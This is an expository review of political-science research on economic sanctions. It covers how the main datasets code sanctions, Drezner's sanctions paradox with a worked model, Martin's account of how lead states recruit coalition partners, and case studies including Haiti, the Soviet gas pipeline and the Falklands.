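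Case counts in the Global Sanctions Data Base are not comparable with those in TIES, because its team does not treat tariffs as sanctions and merges measures that one sender imposed on one target in the same year. In the third release, merging reduced 196 separate sanctions to 53 cases. That release also added a flag that separates unilateral from multilateral sanctions. Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues (2022) write in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that researchers and policymakers had asked for it.

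The team scores each objective the sender announced separately, as total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure or still in force. Coders rely on official statements, or on press reports that confirm them indirectly, and Syropoulos and colleagues warn that such assessments are highly subjective and may be biased. Any bias probably inflates the success rate, because a government that lifts sanctions has an incentive to say they worked. Felbermayr and colleagues report that, of the 455 cases in which the sender cited human rights, about 40% are still in force, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure. About two-thirds of the cases that have ended therefore count as successes. HSE's success rate for all goals is half that, and HSE counts a case as a success only if its coders judge that the sanctions helped.

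Average durations in the Global Sanctions Data Base can mislead if they include only sanctions that have ended. Among sanctions since lifted, those imposed in the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, and those imposed in the 2010s lasted 2.7 years. But the data stop in 2023, so a sanction imposed in 2015 could enter the average only if it ended within about eight years, while one imposed in 1955 had almost seventy. This problem, called censoring, lowers the average for recent decades. Some of the decline may be because governments now give up sooner, but these averages cannot show how much.

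The narrower EUSANCT dataset covers 326 sanctions that the EU, the UN and the US threatened or imposed between 1989 and 2015. Weber and Schneider (2022) merged and updated TIES, HSE and other sources to build it, as described in *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US*. They found that sanctions had become neither more common nor more successful overall during the period. The US was the most active sender, but the EU and the UN appeared more successful. Because EUSANCT builds on the older datasets, and the Global Sanctions Data Base also incorporates their cases, agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent datasets would be.

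### Haiti, 1991–94, coded twice

In September 1991 the Haitian army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, and General Raoul Cédras took power. The Organization of American States called on its members to cut trade, and the United States imposed an embargo that autumn. The UN Security Council added a binding oil and arms embargo in June 1993. It suspended the embargo in August, after Cédras agreed to let Aristide return, and restored it in October because he broke the agreement. In September 1994, with an American invasion force on its way, Cédras agreed to step down. Aristide returned the following month and the Council lifted the sanctions.

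The two HSE scores below are the researchers' own. The other entries come from applying each project's published rules to this history, and the TIES coders may have coded it differently.

| | HSE | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Did the senders get what they wanted? | Yes: 4 out of 4 | Yes: complete acquiescence or a negotiated settlement |
| Did the sanctions help? | No: 1 out of 4 | Not coded |
| Overall | Failure (4 × 1 = 4) | Success, at least if settlements count |
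| Length | 3 years | About 3 years, or two shorter cases |

Hufbauer and colleagues gave the sanctions the lowest contribution score because the embargo drove Haitians to flee toward the United States, and they judged that military measures had outweighed any effect of the sanctions. Pape's timing rule gives the same result, since Cédras held out for three years under sanctions and gave way when troops were on their way. TIES, by contrast, does not require coders to decide why he left.

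HSE's verdict on Haiti depends on a single judgment about how much the sanctions contributed to the outcome. A historian might argue that the embargo isolated the junta and prepared the ground for an invasion, and Hufbauer and colleagues say that sanctions are often a necessary prelude to stronger measures. A contribution score of 3 instead of 1 would raise the total to 12 and make Haiti a clear success.

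In TIES, a case ends when the sender removes its sanctions, but it is unclear whether the suspension of August 1993 counts as removal. A coder who decides that it does would close the first case with a negotiated settlement and open a second in October. TIES would then have two successes, each shorter than the real confrontation, where HSE has one failure.

Neither method captures how participation changed. At first the embargo was largely limited to the Americas, and European firms could trade with Haiti legally. By 1994 every UN member was required to take part. HSE's cooperation scale cannot show this growth within a single observation, and it could not show a coalition shrinking either.

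### No record of who leaves

HSE's cooperation score comes closer to recording the commitment partners made at the outset than how well they kept it, which is the most important gap in the data for research on coalition decay. Hufbauer and colleagues do not define the score that way, but they illustrate the scale with the "early phases" of the sanctions on Cuba and the "early years" of CoCom. The clearest example is Iraq, where the top score of 4 does not capture the coalition's later decline. They use the UN sanctions of the 1990s to illustrate that score, but later in the same book they write that the coalition progressively frayed after the Gulf War and by 1999 "showed major tears".

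TIES lists the senders in each case but gives the case only one end date. If Canada joined an American sanction and dropped out after a year while the United States continued for ten, TIES would still list Canada as a sender and record the case as lasting ten years. When EU members adopt a common policy, the coders usually treat the EU as a single sender, which hides any disagreement among its members.

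The yearly country pairs in the Global Sanctions Data Base look more promising, because in principle one pair can drop out while others remain, which could show a government ending its own sanctions. But UN and EU sanctions bind all members, so the pairs for a UN case appear and disappear together, whether or not individual governments enforce the sanctions at their borders. The multilateral flag cannot show how many members a coalition has or whether any have left. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel 2023) has data on how sanctions end, but a coalition can lose members long before that.

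Researchers therefore usually have to infer decay. They can read diplomatic histories and news reports for signs of backsliding, which is reliable but slow and favors famous cases. They can compare how long multilateral and unilateral sanctions last, which does not reveal when any particular member left. Or they can look for members whose trade with the target recovers, but this method can be badly misleading. Syropoulos and colleagues estimated that the 2014 sanctions reduced senders' trade with Russia by 21% on average, but their estimate for Portugal was positive and statistically significant. Anyone who judged participation by trade alone would have recorded Portugal as having left, although it was still bound by the EU's sanctions.

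## The sanctions paradox: expected conflict and weak concessions

The best-known sanctions, such as those on Cuba and Iraq, have been between enemies. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that scholars who focused on such cases had missed quieter and more successful pressure between allies.

He contrasts the sanctions on Iraq with American pressure on Israel. The UN sanctions of August 1990 cost Iraq about half of its prewar national product, and all of its major trading partners cooperated with them. Even so, Saddam Hussein gave up none of Kuwait until an army drove his forces out. A year later the United States, acting alone, delayed and then refused $10 billion in loan guarantees for Israel because Israel was building new housing in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir would not stop the building, and American and Israeli officials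 agree that he lost the June 1992 election because of this. That August his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted a freeze on new settlements in return for the guarantees.

Drezner attributes the difference to conflict expectations, the extent to which sender and target expect further disputes with each other. A government that expects more disputes has more reason to fear that a concession now will weaken it later. Such expectations make a sender more willing to impose sanctions but a target less willing to concede. Governments therefore use sanctions most often where they achieve least, which is the paradox of the title. Drezner had already set out the argument formally in a 1998 article, *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*.

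### Why a sender might prefer deadlock

In the model, the sender first threatens to cut off some trade, aid or finance unless the target meets a demand. The target either concedes or stands firm. If it stands firm, the sender can back down, which restores the status quo, or carry out the threat. Drezner calls this last outcome deadlock, because the sanctions are in force and the target still refuses.

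In a deadlock, both sides lose business they valued. In the model, each knows how much the other would lose, so the target can tell whether the sender is bluffing. The target will ignore the threat unless the sender would rather live with a deadlock than back down and accept the status quo.

A government that looked only at its own losses would never have that preference, because in a deadlock it would suffer losses without gaining any concessions. But a government that expects to face the same opponent again also cares about their relative positions. If the sanctions hurt the target more than the sender, the sender will be better placed in the next dispute. It will also have shown that it carries out its threats. These advantages matter little between allies, so a sender will threaten an ally only if its own losses would be small and the ally's large.

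The target's reasoning is similar. When it concedes to a rival, it loses whatever it gives up, and the rival gains leverage and a reputation for toughness that it can use next time. A concession to an ally carries much less of this second loss. (The model treats the sender as a single government. Coalitions are the subject of Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, published in 2000.)

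### A worked example

A simplified version of Drezner's model, which does not use his own algebra, reproduces the paradox. Suppose that in a deadlock the sender loses *s* and the target loses *t*. Each government also cares how its loss compares with the other's, so the sender counts its loss as *s* + *k*(*s* − *t*) and the target counts its loss as *t* + *k*(*t* − *s*). The number *k* represents conflict expectations, and it is zero when governments expect no further disputes and rises with the number they expect.

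In a deadlock the sender loses *s* but pulls ahead of the target by *t* − *s*. It therefore prefers deadlock to the status quo if:

*k*(*t* − *s*) > *s*

A concession worth *x* costs the target *x* and gives the sender *x*, so the target falls behind by 2*x*. The target counts this as a loss of *x* + 2*kx*, and it counts a deadlock as a loss of *t* + *k*(*t* − *s*). The largest concession it will make is the one that makes these equal:

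*x* = [*t* + *k*(*t* − *s*)] / (1 + 2*k*)

Let a deadlock cost the target $10 billion and the sender $2 billion, and let *k* be 0.5 between allies and 2 between rivals.

Against an ally, the sender values its relative advantage at 0.5 × 8 = $4 billion, which exceeds its own loss of $2 billion, so the threat is credible. The ally counts a deadlock as a loss of $14 billion and each billion it concedes as a loss of $2 billion, so it will concede up to $7 billion.

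Against a rival, the sender values the same advantage at 2 × 8 = $16 billion and is much more eager to act. The rival counts a deadlock as a loss of $26 billion but each billion conceded as a loss of $5 billion, so it will concede only 26 ÷ 5 = $5.2 billion.

If a deadlock would cost the sender $6 billion instead of $2 billion, the sender leaves its ally alone, because an advantage worth 0.5 × 4 = $2 billion does not cover its loss. It still sanctions its rival, which now offers at most $3.6 billion. The four results follow the pattern that Drezner predicts:

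| | Ally (*k* = 0.5) | Rival (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Target loses much more than sender (10 and 2) | Threat; concession up to 7 (Drezner: "significant") | Threat; concession up to 5.2 ("moderate") |
| Target loses somewhat more (10 and 6) | No threat | Threat; concession up to 3.6 ("minor") |

A target that expects conflict offers less, even though that expectation makes a deadlock worse for it too. This is because a concession moves value from one side to the other, which widens the gap between them by twice the concession's size. A deadlock hurts both sides, so it widens the gap only by the difference between their losses.

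If the target can offer any amount, as assumed so far, it offers just enough to satisfy the sender, and sanctions either never begin or end very quickly. Drezner's model produces lasting sanctions only if conflict expectations are high and the demand cannot be divided. Suppose the sender in the first example makes an all-or-nothing demand worth $6 billion. The ally gives in, since it would have conceded up to $7 billion. The rival refuses, and the sender keeps the sanctions in place because it still prefers deadlock to backing down.

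### Tests on past sanctions, Russia and Korea

Drezner first tested the model on the HSE data, using alliances and long-standing rivalries to indicate expectations of conflict. He reports strong support for both halves of the paradox. The model also did better than two other explanations: that leaders impose sanctions to satisfy voters who want something done, and that sanctions work by warning of military force. The first could not explain when senders used sanctions, and a threat of force had no significant effect on outcomes by itself. However, most of the cases come from the Cold War, and the problems with HSE's coding also affect these results.

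His second test uses Russia's pressure on the other 14 former Soviet republics in their first five years of independence. In *Evaluating the evidence* (1999), a chapter of the book, he counts 39 attempts at coercion. Russia mostly wanted military bases, old Soviet assets, signatures on treaties, better treatment of ethnic Russians or stakes in strategic industries. By his count, 59% of the attempts succeeded. Russia coerced its adversaries more often than its allies and accepted greater losses in doing so, but the allies conceded far more.

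Because there were so few cases, Drezner added a Boolean analysis, which records each factor as present or absent and looks for combinations that always accompany the outcome. States made significant concessions if and only if they expected little conflict and faced no military threat. The most effective pressure also attracted the least attention. President Boris Yeltsin announced economic pressure on Ukraine on national television, while Russia said little about its more effective pressure on Belarus and Central Asia.

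This evidence fits the model well, but a country's dependence on Russian energy could explain both its friendliness toward Russia and its concessions. A dependent country may stay on good terms with Russia because a quarrel would do it too much harm. Drezner treats conflict expectations as fixed before the dispute starts, though he concedes that sanctions might change them.

Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, applied the model to the same countries in the 2000s. Russia still used sanctions extensively, but with considerably less success than in the 1990s, and the model's predictions were less accurate. Hillebrand and Bervoets tentatively suggest that Russia's neighbors responded to its early victories by finding other trading partners and energy suppliers. If so, a sender can lose leverage by winning, which a model of a single dispute cannot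 capture.

The Korean cases come closest to a controlled comparison. The United States tried to stop South Korea's nuclear weapons program in the mid-1970s and North Korea's in the early 1990s, and would not compromise on its demand in either case. Drezner judges that refusal would have hurt the two countries about equally. South Korea did not see the United States as a threat and gave in to economic pressure, which Washington and Seoul kept quiet until afterwards. North Korea expected many more disputes with the United States and would not meet all of the demands without substantial compensation, so the United States offered inducements. It is hard to establish that the harm would have been equal, though, because South Korea relied on American protection, and a break with the United States would have put its security at risk as well as its economy.

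### Threats that never had to be carried out

If both sides lose from a deadlock, they have a reason to settle before sanctions start. Senders therefore end up imposing sanctions mainly on the targets least likely to yield. This selection effect prompted the TIES dataset, and Drezner (2003) set out to measure it in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*.

Models other than Drezner's also predict more success at the threat stage than after sanctions are imposed. If governments had full information and could divide every demand, they would settle every credible threat and never impose sanctions. Theorists explain real sanctions by relaxing one or more of these assumptions. Drezner assumes that demands cannot be divided and that each side fears the other will exploit a concession. Others assume that a government does not know how determined its opponent is.

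That prediction is hard to check for security disputes because both governments may want to keep a successful threat secret. HSE's second edition scored four of its five threat-only cases as complete successes, but five cases are too few for a test. Its coverage of Russia is also thin. Drezner found 39 Russian attempts, while the institute that maintains HSE listed five, with a success rate of 40%.

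He therefore turned to economic and regulatory disputes, in which American law often requires an official threat. He combined existing data on 195 cases from the mid-1970s onward and compared the share of targets that made significant concessions:

| US demand | Threat only | Sanctions imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 56% of 71 cases | 33% of 15 |
| Enforce labor standards | 58% of 26 | 0% of 7 |
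| Enforce environmental rules | 92% of 38 | 53% of 38 |
| All | 67% of 135 | 42% of 60 |

The difference for trade barriers narrowly missed statistical significance, but the others were clearly significant. Some successful sanctions were also extremely short. In many environmental cases, the target changed its behavior within days, once it saw that the United States was not bluffing.

These figures show that most successes come early, since 90 of the 115 targets that made significant concessions did so before the United States imposed anything. They are weaker evidence that imposed sanctions are the hard cases, because a target that defies a threat moves into the right-hand column if the sender follows through, which automatically raises the success rate on the left. Early concessions followed 46% of all 195 threats, barely more than the 42% success rate for imposed sanctions.

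*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) counts all threats in the TIES data, which include security disputes, and finds that sanctions succeeded more often than threats, the reverse of Drezner's result. Targets yielded to 21.4% of 625 threats and to 32.6% of the 285 sanctions that followed. Excluding the threats that led to sanctions, as Drezner does, would raise the threat-stage rate to 39%. Threats would then have the higher success rate, but by a much smaller margin than in Drezner's own figures.

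### Do allies really concede more?

Researchers have tested Drezner's claim about allies many times, with contradictory results. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, list studies on every side. Susan Allen agreed with Drezner that sanctions on allies are more likely to succeed. Cooper Drury found no support for this, and neither did Valentin Krustev and Clifton Morgan. Irfan Nooruddin and Bryan Early each found that American sanctions are less likely to succeed against allies. (Drezner objects that Nooruddin's method has no threat stage and mixes up success with duration, which gives great weight to a few endless embargoes such as Cuba's.)

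The choice of factors in a regression can produce a misleading result, so Bapat and colleagues ran a regression for every possible combination of 18 factors from the literature, 262,143 in all, on TIES cases from 1971 to 2000. Neither a formal alliance nor a long-standing rivalry had a systematic effect on success, at the threat stage or after sanctions were imposed. Severe costs to the target, which also matter in Drezner's model, were associated with success regardless of which other factors the regression included.

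Morgan and Kobayashi's results support only one part of the paradox. Governments were significantly more likely to threaten sanctions against states whose alliances differed from their own, and against states with which they had an ongoing military dispute, which supports the claim that rivals turn to sanctions more readily. But targets whose alliances were similar to the sender's were no more likely to yield to a threat, and they were significantly less likely to yield once the sender had imposed sanctions. Allies that hold out that long may be unusually determined, which could explain why they yielded less often after sanctions were imposed, but not why they were no more likely to yield to threats.

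In Drezner's defense, he predicts the size of concessions, while these studies record only success or failure. A shared alliance is also only a rough measure of whether two governments expect conflict. And if pressure on allies is quieter, datasets built largely from news reports will miss some of its successes. These points are reasonable, but together they would explain away almost any contrary result. The claim that senders threaten rivals more often is now better supported than the claim that rivals concede less.

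Morgan and Kobayashi also question whether sanctions are a bargaining process at all. They tested a model that Morgan himself had developed with Anne Miers in 1999. In it, the sender does not know whether the target is weak, and would yield once sanctions began, or tough, and would hold out regardless. Weak targets sometimes defy a threat in the hope that the sender will back down, and the sender sometimes imposes sanctions to call their bluff. This leads to six predictions:

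| Prediction | Main result |
|---|---|
| Threats work better if sanctions would cost the sender little | Supported, but not after adding other factors |
| Threats work better if the issue matters greatly to the sender | Opposite |
| Senders impose sanctions more often if the target would lose little | Opposite |
| Senders impose sanctions more often if the issue matters greatly to the target | No clear effect |
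| Imposed sanctions work better if they cost the sender a lot | No clear effect |
| Imposed sanctions work better if the issue matters less to the sender | No clear effect |

Several of these predictions are counterintuitive, which makes them a good test of the theory. The third assumes that a target that defies a threat despite having much to lose is probably tough, so sanctions would be pointless. In practice, senders were more likely to impose sanctions when the target had much to lose. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that the two sides pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory assumes.

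The test is not decisive against Drezner. His model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, which rules out this kind of bluffing. The measures are also crude, since an issue counts as important to the sender only if it involves military action, territory or arms supplies. But the authors argue that almost any bargaining model would imply similar behavior, and the results barely changed when they left out trade disputes or counted negotiated settlements as successes.

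Their alternative starts from the firms that trade. A company that loses a customer to sanctions finds another, changes its business or closes. Most of the cost is therefore a one-time loss early on, which the company does not recover when the sanctions are lifted. If a sender bans $3 million a year in trade, the target does not necessarily lose $3 million every year. The target may defy the threat because it expects lax enforcement, pay to adjust if it is wrong, and then have little reason to concede. This would explain why threats matter, and why targets that yield after sanctions are imposed tend to do so within months.

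### Why sanctions on rivals should last

In Drezner's model, a deadlock between rivals can continue indefinitely because each side prefers it to giving way. The target thinks the concession would be worse for it than the sanctions. The sender would like the concession but can do without it, since the sanctions hurt the target more than the sender. Drezner expects sanctions on an ally to usually end at the threat stage or soon afterwards.

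In the simplified model, a sender also tolerates more erosion of its sanctions against a rival than against an ally. In the first example, a deadlock cost the target $10 billion and the sender $2 billion. If the target then finds new suppliers, its loss shrinks and so does the sender's advantage. A sender facing an ally gives up when the target's loss falls below $6 billion. Against a rival, it continues until the loss falls below $3 billion, when 70% of the economic effect has gone. The American embargo on Cuba continued through three decades of Soviet support for the Cuban economy. This is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for it, because American domestic politics alone could have kept the embargo in place.

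A deadlock like this can end without force only if one side's calculation changes. The sender can reduce its demand to something the target is willing to give, or add an inducement, as the United States did with North Korea. A lasting improvement in relations would lower both sides' expectations of conflict, but Drezner thinks diplomacy can change those expectations only marginally.

Morgan and Kobayashi's account also allows sanctions to last for decades, but for a different reason. Once firms have adjusted, the sanctions cost both countries little, and neither government gains much by ending the dispute. Duration models, which estimate how the chance of sanctions ending changes over time, can show whether sanctions on rivals last longer, but that result would fit both explanations. Their predictions differ when a rivalry eases while sanctions are still in force. Drezner's model predicts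 that the target will become more willing to concede. In Morgan and Kobayashi's account, if firms have already adjusted, better relations may persuade the sender to lift the sanctions, but the target will have little reason to make concessions in return.

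## How a lead state recruits sanctions partners

Drezner's model treats the sender as a single government, but most governments trade too little with any one target to hurt it badly alone. In 110 HSE cases that Drezner examined in 2000, the primary sender accounted for about 18% of the target's trade on average. Other governments cooperated significantly in only 10 cases, where the senders together accounted for 56%. In 61 cases, the primary sender got no cooperation.

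In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin argued that lead states often use persuasion, threats and promises to recruit sanctions partners, much as they do to try to influence the target. How hard this is depends on what the potential partners want.

### Coincidence, coercion and coadjustment

Suppose states A and B could both sanction the same target. Taking part lowers a state's payoff by 3. Each state that takes part adds to the pressure on the target, and this extra pressure is worth 4 to a state that cares a lot about the dispute and 2 to a state that cares less. (The numbers are illustrative, not Martin's.) In each table, A's payoff comes first.

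If both states care a lot, their interests coincide:

| Coincidence | B sanctions | B trades |
|---|---|---|
| **A sanctions** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **A trades** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

When two states each do better by imposing sanctions, whatever the other does, the lead state has little to do except propose a date and a list of goods. This situation is most likely when the target is weak or the senders share an ideology, as Western governments did during the Cold War.

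Martin calls the problem coercion if only A cares a lot:

| Coercion | B sanctions | B trades |
|---|---|---|
| **A sanctions** | 5, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **A trades** | 4, -1 | 0, 0 |

The lead state, A, will impose sanctions even if it has to act alone. Its potential partner, B, knows this and prefers to keep trading while A imposes sanctions. But B would lose only 1 by joining, while A would gain 4, so both would benefit if A paid B between 1 and 4 to join. A could also threaten B with a penalty greater than 1.

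A lead state may have to offer a potential partner more to join if it enforces its own sanctions well. When one exporter leaves a market, those that stay can charge more, so the partner would give up more profit by joining. In the standard textbook model of two identical exporters, the one that remains earns 2.25 times its previous profit.

If neither state cares enough to act alone, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Martin calls coadjustment:

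| Coadjustment | B sanctions | B trades |
|---|---|---|
| **A sanctions** | 1, 1 | -1, 2 |
| **A trades** | 2, -1 | 0, 0 |

Sometimes two states would both be better off with joint sanctions than with none, but each is tempted to leave the sanctioning to the other, and neither is a natural leader. A state that wants sanctions then has to arrange for each side to see what the other is doing and to withdraw if the other cheats. Martin expects international organizations to help with this.

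Most recorded sanctions have a clear leader and reluctant followers, which fits the coercion game. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, warns that this pattern may be partly a selection effect. If every government waits for another to lead, nobody imposes sanctions and the case never enters a dataset.

### Why partners believe a threat or a promise

In the coercion game, A ties the sanctions to something else that B wants, such as aid, market access or military cooperation. Martin calls this tactical issue linkage, and it works only if B believes A will follow through.

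Suppose A, the lead state, threatens to restrict exports from B, a potential partner. If A did so, B would lose 2 and A would lose 1. If B still refuses to join, A gains nothing by carrying out the threat and loses 1. B can see this in advance and ignore the threat. A promise of payment has a similar weakness, because once B has joined, A is tempted to keep the money.

Martin's solution relies on audience costs, the losses a government suffers with voters, legislators or other governments if it publicly goes back on its word. If A would lose more than 1 by backing down, it will carry out the threat. B therefore joins, so in her model A never has to carry out the threat.

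A lead state can raise its own audience costs by choosing sanctions that visibly hurt it. A government that has made its exporters give up a market will anger them if it then lets foreign competitors take over the business. It therefore has a strong reason to put pressure on governments that refuse to join, and those governments know it. Sanctions that do the lead state little harm don't give it this reason.

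Visible costs also show how much the sender cares, as Carter's grain embargo did. The political scientist James Fearon later separated the two mechanisms. A government "sinks costs" if it bears a loss whatever happens next, and "ties its hands" if it loses only if it backs down. Giving up exports does some of both. The difference matters to a potential partner because a sender may care deeply about the target and still be unwilling to punish an ally.

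International organizations can make linkage more credible too. Their members bargain over many subjects for years, so a government that breaks a promise about sanctions may find it harder to get its way on other matters. Members can also use the organization to trade concessions on one subject for support on another. Martin has since taken a more modest view, arguing in *International institutions* (Martin 2017) that organizations can impose only limited penalties on members that break commitments. Membership may matter more as a costly signal, because governments must accept certain burdens to join.

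### The evidence from 99 cases

Martin tested her argument on 99 sanctions cases since 1945, adding some variables of her own to the HSE data. She tried to explain HSE's cooperation scores rather than its disputed success scores, using ordered probit, a method for outcomes that can be ranked but have no exact scale.

Governments cooperated more on sanctions when the lead state bore heavy costs and when an international organization was involved. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) describe the correlation between cooperation and an international organization's involvement as strong.

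Martin also modeled the number of countries taking part. Each new sender appeared to make others more likely to join, which makes the size of a coalition very hard to predict. In every scenario she calculated, the 95% confidence interval included a single sender with no partners.

King (1989), in *Event Count Models for International Relations*, used data from Martin and from Hufbauer and Schott to study 75 sanctions cases since the First World War, with an average of 3.4 senders. The cost to the primary sender ran from 1 (a net gain) to 4 (a major loss), and each step up was associated with about 4.3 more countries taking part. That estimate corrects for the fact that the data leave out cases in which nobody imposed sanctions, and without the correction it would be about 1.7. Countries were also more likely to join if the target was economically and politically weak.

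King found less contagion when the United States led, which he attributed to its habit of acting without first securing its allies' support. But he inferred contagion indirectly, from coalition sizes that varied far more than they would if governments decided independently. The same variation could also arise if some causes are more popular than others for reasons the model leaves out.

The link between cost and cooperation also has several possible explanations. Martin's variable measures the economic cost to the primary sender, and she only assumes that audience costs rise with it. Grave crises could lead to both expensive sanctions and willing partners. King mentions that senders may also look harder for help when sanctions are expensive. The correlation between cooperation and organizations is similarly ambiguous, because an organization may endorse sanctions only after its members have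 agreed to them.

Martin thought the results contradicted hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international cooperation depends on one dominant state. Mansfield (1995), in *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions*, was not convinced, and read the combined findings of Martin and the HSE team as suggesting that dominant states attract less cooperation than smaller ones but still succeed more often.

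Because correlations could not settle these questions, Martin added four case studies. One covers sanctions over human rights in Latin America, which the United States imposed largely alone. Most of these were cuts in aid, which save the sender money and so do little to convince anyone of its commitment. Another covers CoCom's export controls, and the other two cover episodes in 1982 that involved many of the same governments.

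### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1981–82

In 1981 the Soviet Union was preparing to build a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks were lending money for it, and firms in West Germany, France, Italy and Britain had contracts to supply pipe, turbines and compressors. Much of this equipment used American parts or designs, especially from General Electric.

Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December. President Reagan blamed Moscow, and on 29 December he stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The allies criticized martial law but would not give up the pipeline, because they wanted the gas and unemployment was high in the regions that made the equipment.

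On 18 June 1982, after months of talks had failed to produce the credit limits Washington wanted, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under license. The new rules also covered contracts that European firms had already signed. Drezner describes the American pressure as a threat to start a trade war with NATO allies.

The allies defied the American sanctions. Britain forbade several companies to comply, using a law against foreign interference in its trade. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American company, to deliver its compressors, and the West German and Italian governments backed their own firms. The United States cut off American supplies to the companies that shipped equipment, but soon narrowed the penalties to oil and gas goods.

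On 13 November Reagan lifted the restrictions. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied being party to any such agreement. Siberian gas reached Western Europe through the new pipeline in 1984.

In Martin's terms, this was a coercion game without a credible threat. The United States was asking its allies to give up far more than it would. Reagan had ended the embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, and in July 1982, weeks after extending the pipeline ban, he offered to prolong the grain agreement by a year. European governments could see that he was protecting American farmers, although American manufacturers did lose business, including a large order for pipe-laying machines that went from Caterpillar to its Japanese competitor Komatsu.

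Congress weakened the threat further. Martin notes that American firms lobbied heavily for weaker sanctions and that members of Congress introduced bills to end them. She infers that legislators would not have supported a trade war. Audience costs gave the president a reason to back down, since many of the Americans who cared most about the issue wanted that outcome.

The dispute does not fit Martin's model perfectly, because the United States carried out its threat and briefly penalized European firms. She acknowledges that governments sometimes carry out threats in models where they are unsure of each other's resolve, and such a model seems closer to what happened in the summer of 1982.

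### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. Within about two weeks the other members of the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, had joined Britain in banning Argentine imports. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also took part.

Britain could not take its partners' support for sanctions against Argentina for granted. Keohane and Martin mention public protests in some countries and challenges to the sitting government in others. They think the EC helped Britain mainly by linking sanctions to a separate argument over how much each member paid into the EC budget. This gave Britain and its partners something to trade, and a member that let Britain down would have to face it again in the budget talks. The EC also eased members' fears that others would take over their trade with Argentina.

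Britain had more trouble recruiting partners outside the EC and the Commonwealth. The United States announced sanctions only at the end of April. Japan refused at first, then took minor steps after the United States acted.

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who doubts that institutions have much independent influence, called the case "less than a ringing endorsement" of the theory because cheating had not been a serious concern. Keohane and Martin reply that organizations do more than prevent cheating. A better objection may be that the lack of an organization does not wholly explain the delay. The United States had its own reason to wait, since its secretary of state was trying to mediate between London and Buenos Aires for most of April.

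Britain also had advantages that the United States lacked in the pipeline dispute. It was preparing to fight, so its resolve was clear, and most of its partners did little trade with Argentina. Linkage through the EC is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two cases, but Britain might have won considerable support without it.

### Which governments join

Martin's games treat each state as a single decision-maker. William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg, in *Unilateral versus Multilateral International Sanctions* (1999), start from the interest groups within each state. A steelmaker that competes with imports from the target gains from an import ban, while a company that sells machinery there loses from an export ban. A government that joins a coalition will therefore tend to choose measures that spare its most influential industries. Interest groups in the target matter too.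 Sanctions create shortages, and the people who control the remaining trade can profit from them, so a larger coalition may do more economic harm without putting more political pressure on the regime.

Recruiting a sanctions partner is harder than striking a bargain between two leaders, because a side payment to the partner's government may do nothing for the exporter that loses the contract and lobbies against the sanctions. Mansfield therefore expects the value of an international organization to depend on its members' domestic politics, and warns that member states or interest groups may capture it. Leaders can also resist lobbyists by saying that an international commitment leaves the government no choice.

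Other researchers have looked for traits that make cooperation more likely. Walentek, in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, begins with the coadjustment problem but lets governments meet repeatedly. Let *c* be the net cost of taking part and *b* the benefit to the other state. If the two will face each other again with probability *w*, they can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move, provided that:

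*w* ≥ *c*/*b*

In the coadjustment table, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so cooperation holds only if there is at least a 50% chance of another encounter. A state that cheats gets 2 once and nothing afterwards. A state that cooperates gets 1 each round, and with a 50% chance of continuing it can expect two rounds on average, for the same total of 2.

Reputation can replace repeated dealings. If governments know how a potential partner has treated others, they can cooperate with reliable states and avoid the rest. The condition for cooperation is the same, except that *w* becomes the probability of knowing the partner's record.

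Walentek tested both ideas on the TIES data. Sanctions were more likely to be multilateral if the primary sender had shown strong commitment to past sanctions, and also if it had long belonged to the organization coordinating the current ones. When he refined the analysis, long membership helped only senders with a poor record, so a government known for keeping its sanctions in place could find partners without long membership.

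These tests are indirect because both measures describe only the primary sender and do not show whether it had dealt with a particular partner before. A long membership may also reflect wealth, diplomatic skill or old alliances. The result on reputation fits Martin's account better than it fits pure reciprocity, because a sender's threats and promises are easier to believe when it has a firm record.

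Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, points out that a lead state may not want every partner it could get. Each partner adds pressure, but the lead state has to negotiate with it and keep it in the coalition, which is harder if the two governments disagree about foreign policy in general. Wei found that lead states were less willing to form coalitions with governments whose policy preferences were further from their own, and more willing if the partner would add a lot of coercive power. Some states therefore impose sanctions alone by choice, rather than because they asked for help and failed to get it.

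### What bought or forced support is worth

The governments that can add most to the pressure are often the target's main trading partners, which also have the most to lose. In the coercion game, B is worse off by 1 for as long as the sanctions last. A single payment may persuade B to join, but B would still rather trade afterwards, so A has to keep paying or maintain its threat.

How a lead state pays its partners affects how much leverage it keeps over them. Drezner notes that the first Bush administration forgave large debts to obtain and enforce the UN sanctions on Iraq. Debt relief attracts partners because the lead state cannot easily take it back, but this also leaves the lead state with little leverage later. Annual aid is less generous but easier to withhold.

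Senders can also win partners' support by granting exemptions. Wei recalls that when Western governments sanctioned Russia in 2022, they initially left out Belgium's imports of Russian diamonds, France's imports of uranium and Italy's exports of luxury goods. Germany rejected an oil embargo in April and dropped its opposition a month later. Such exemptions keep a coalition together at the start but weaken the sanctions' economic effect.

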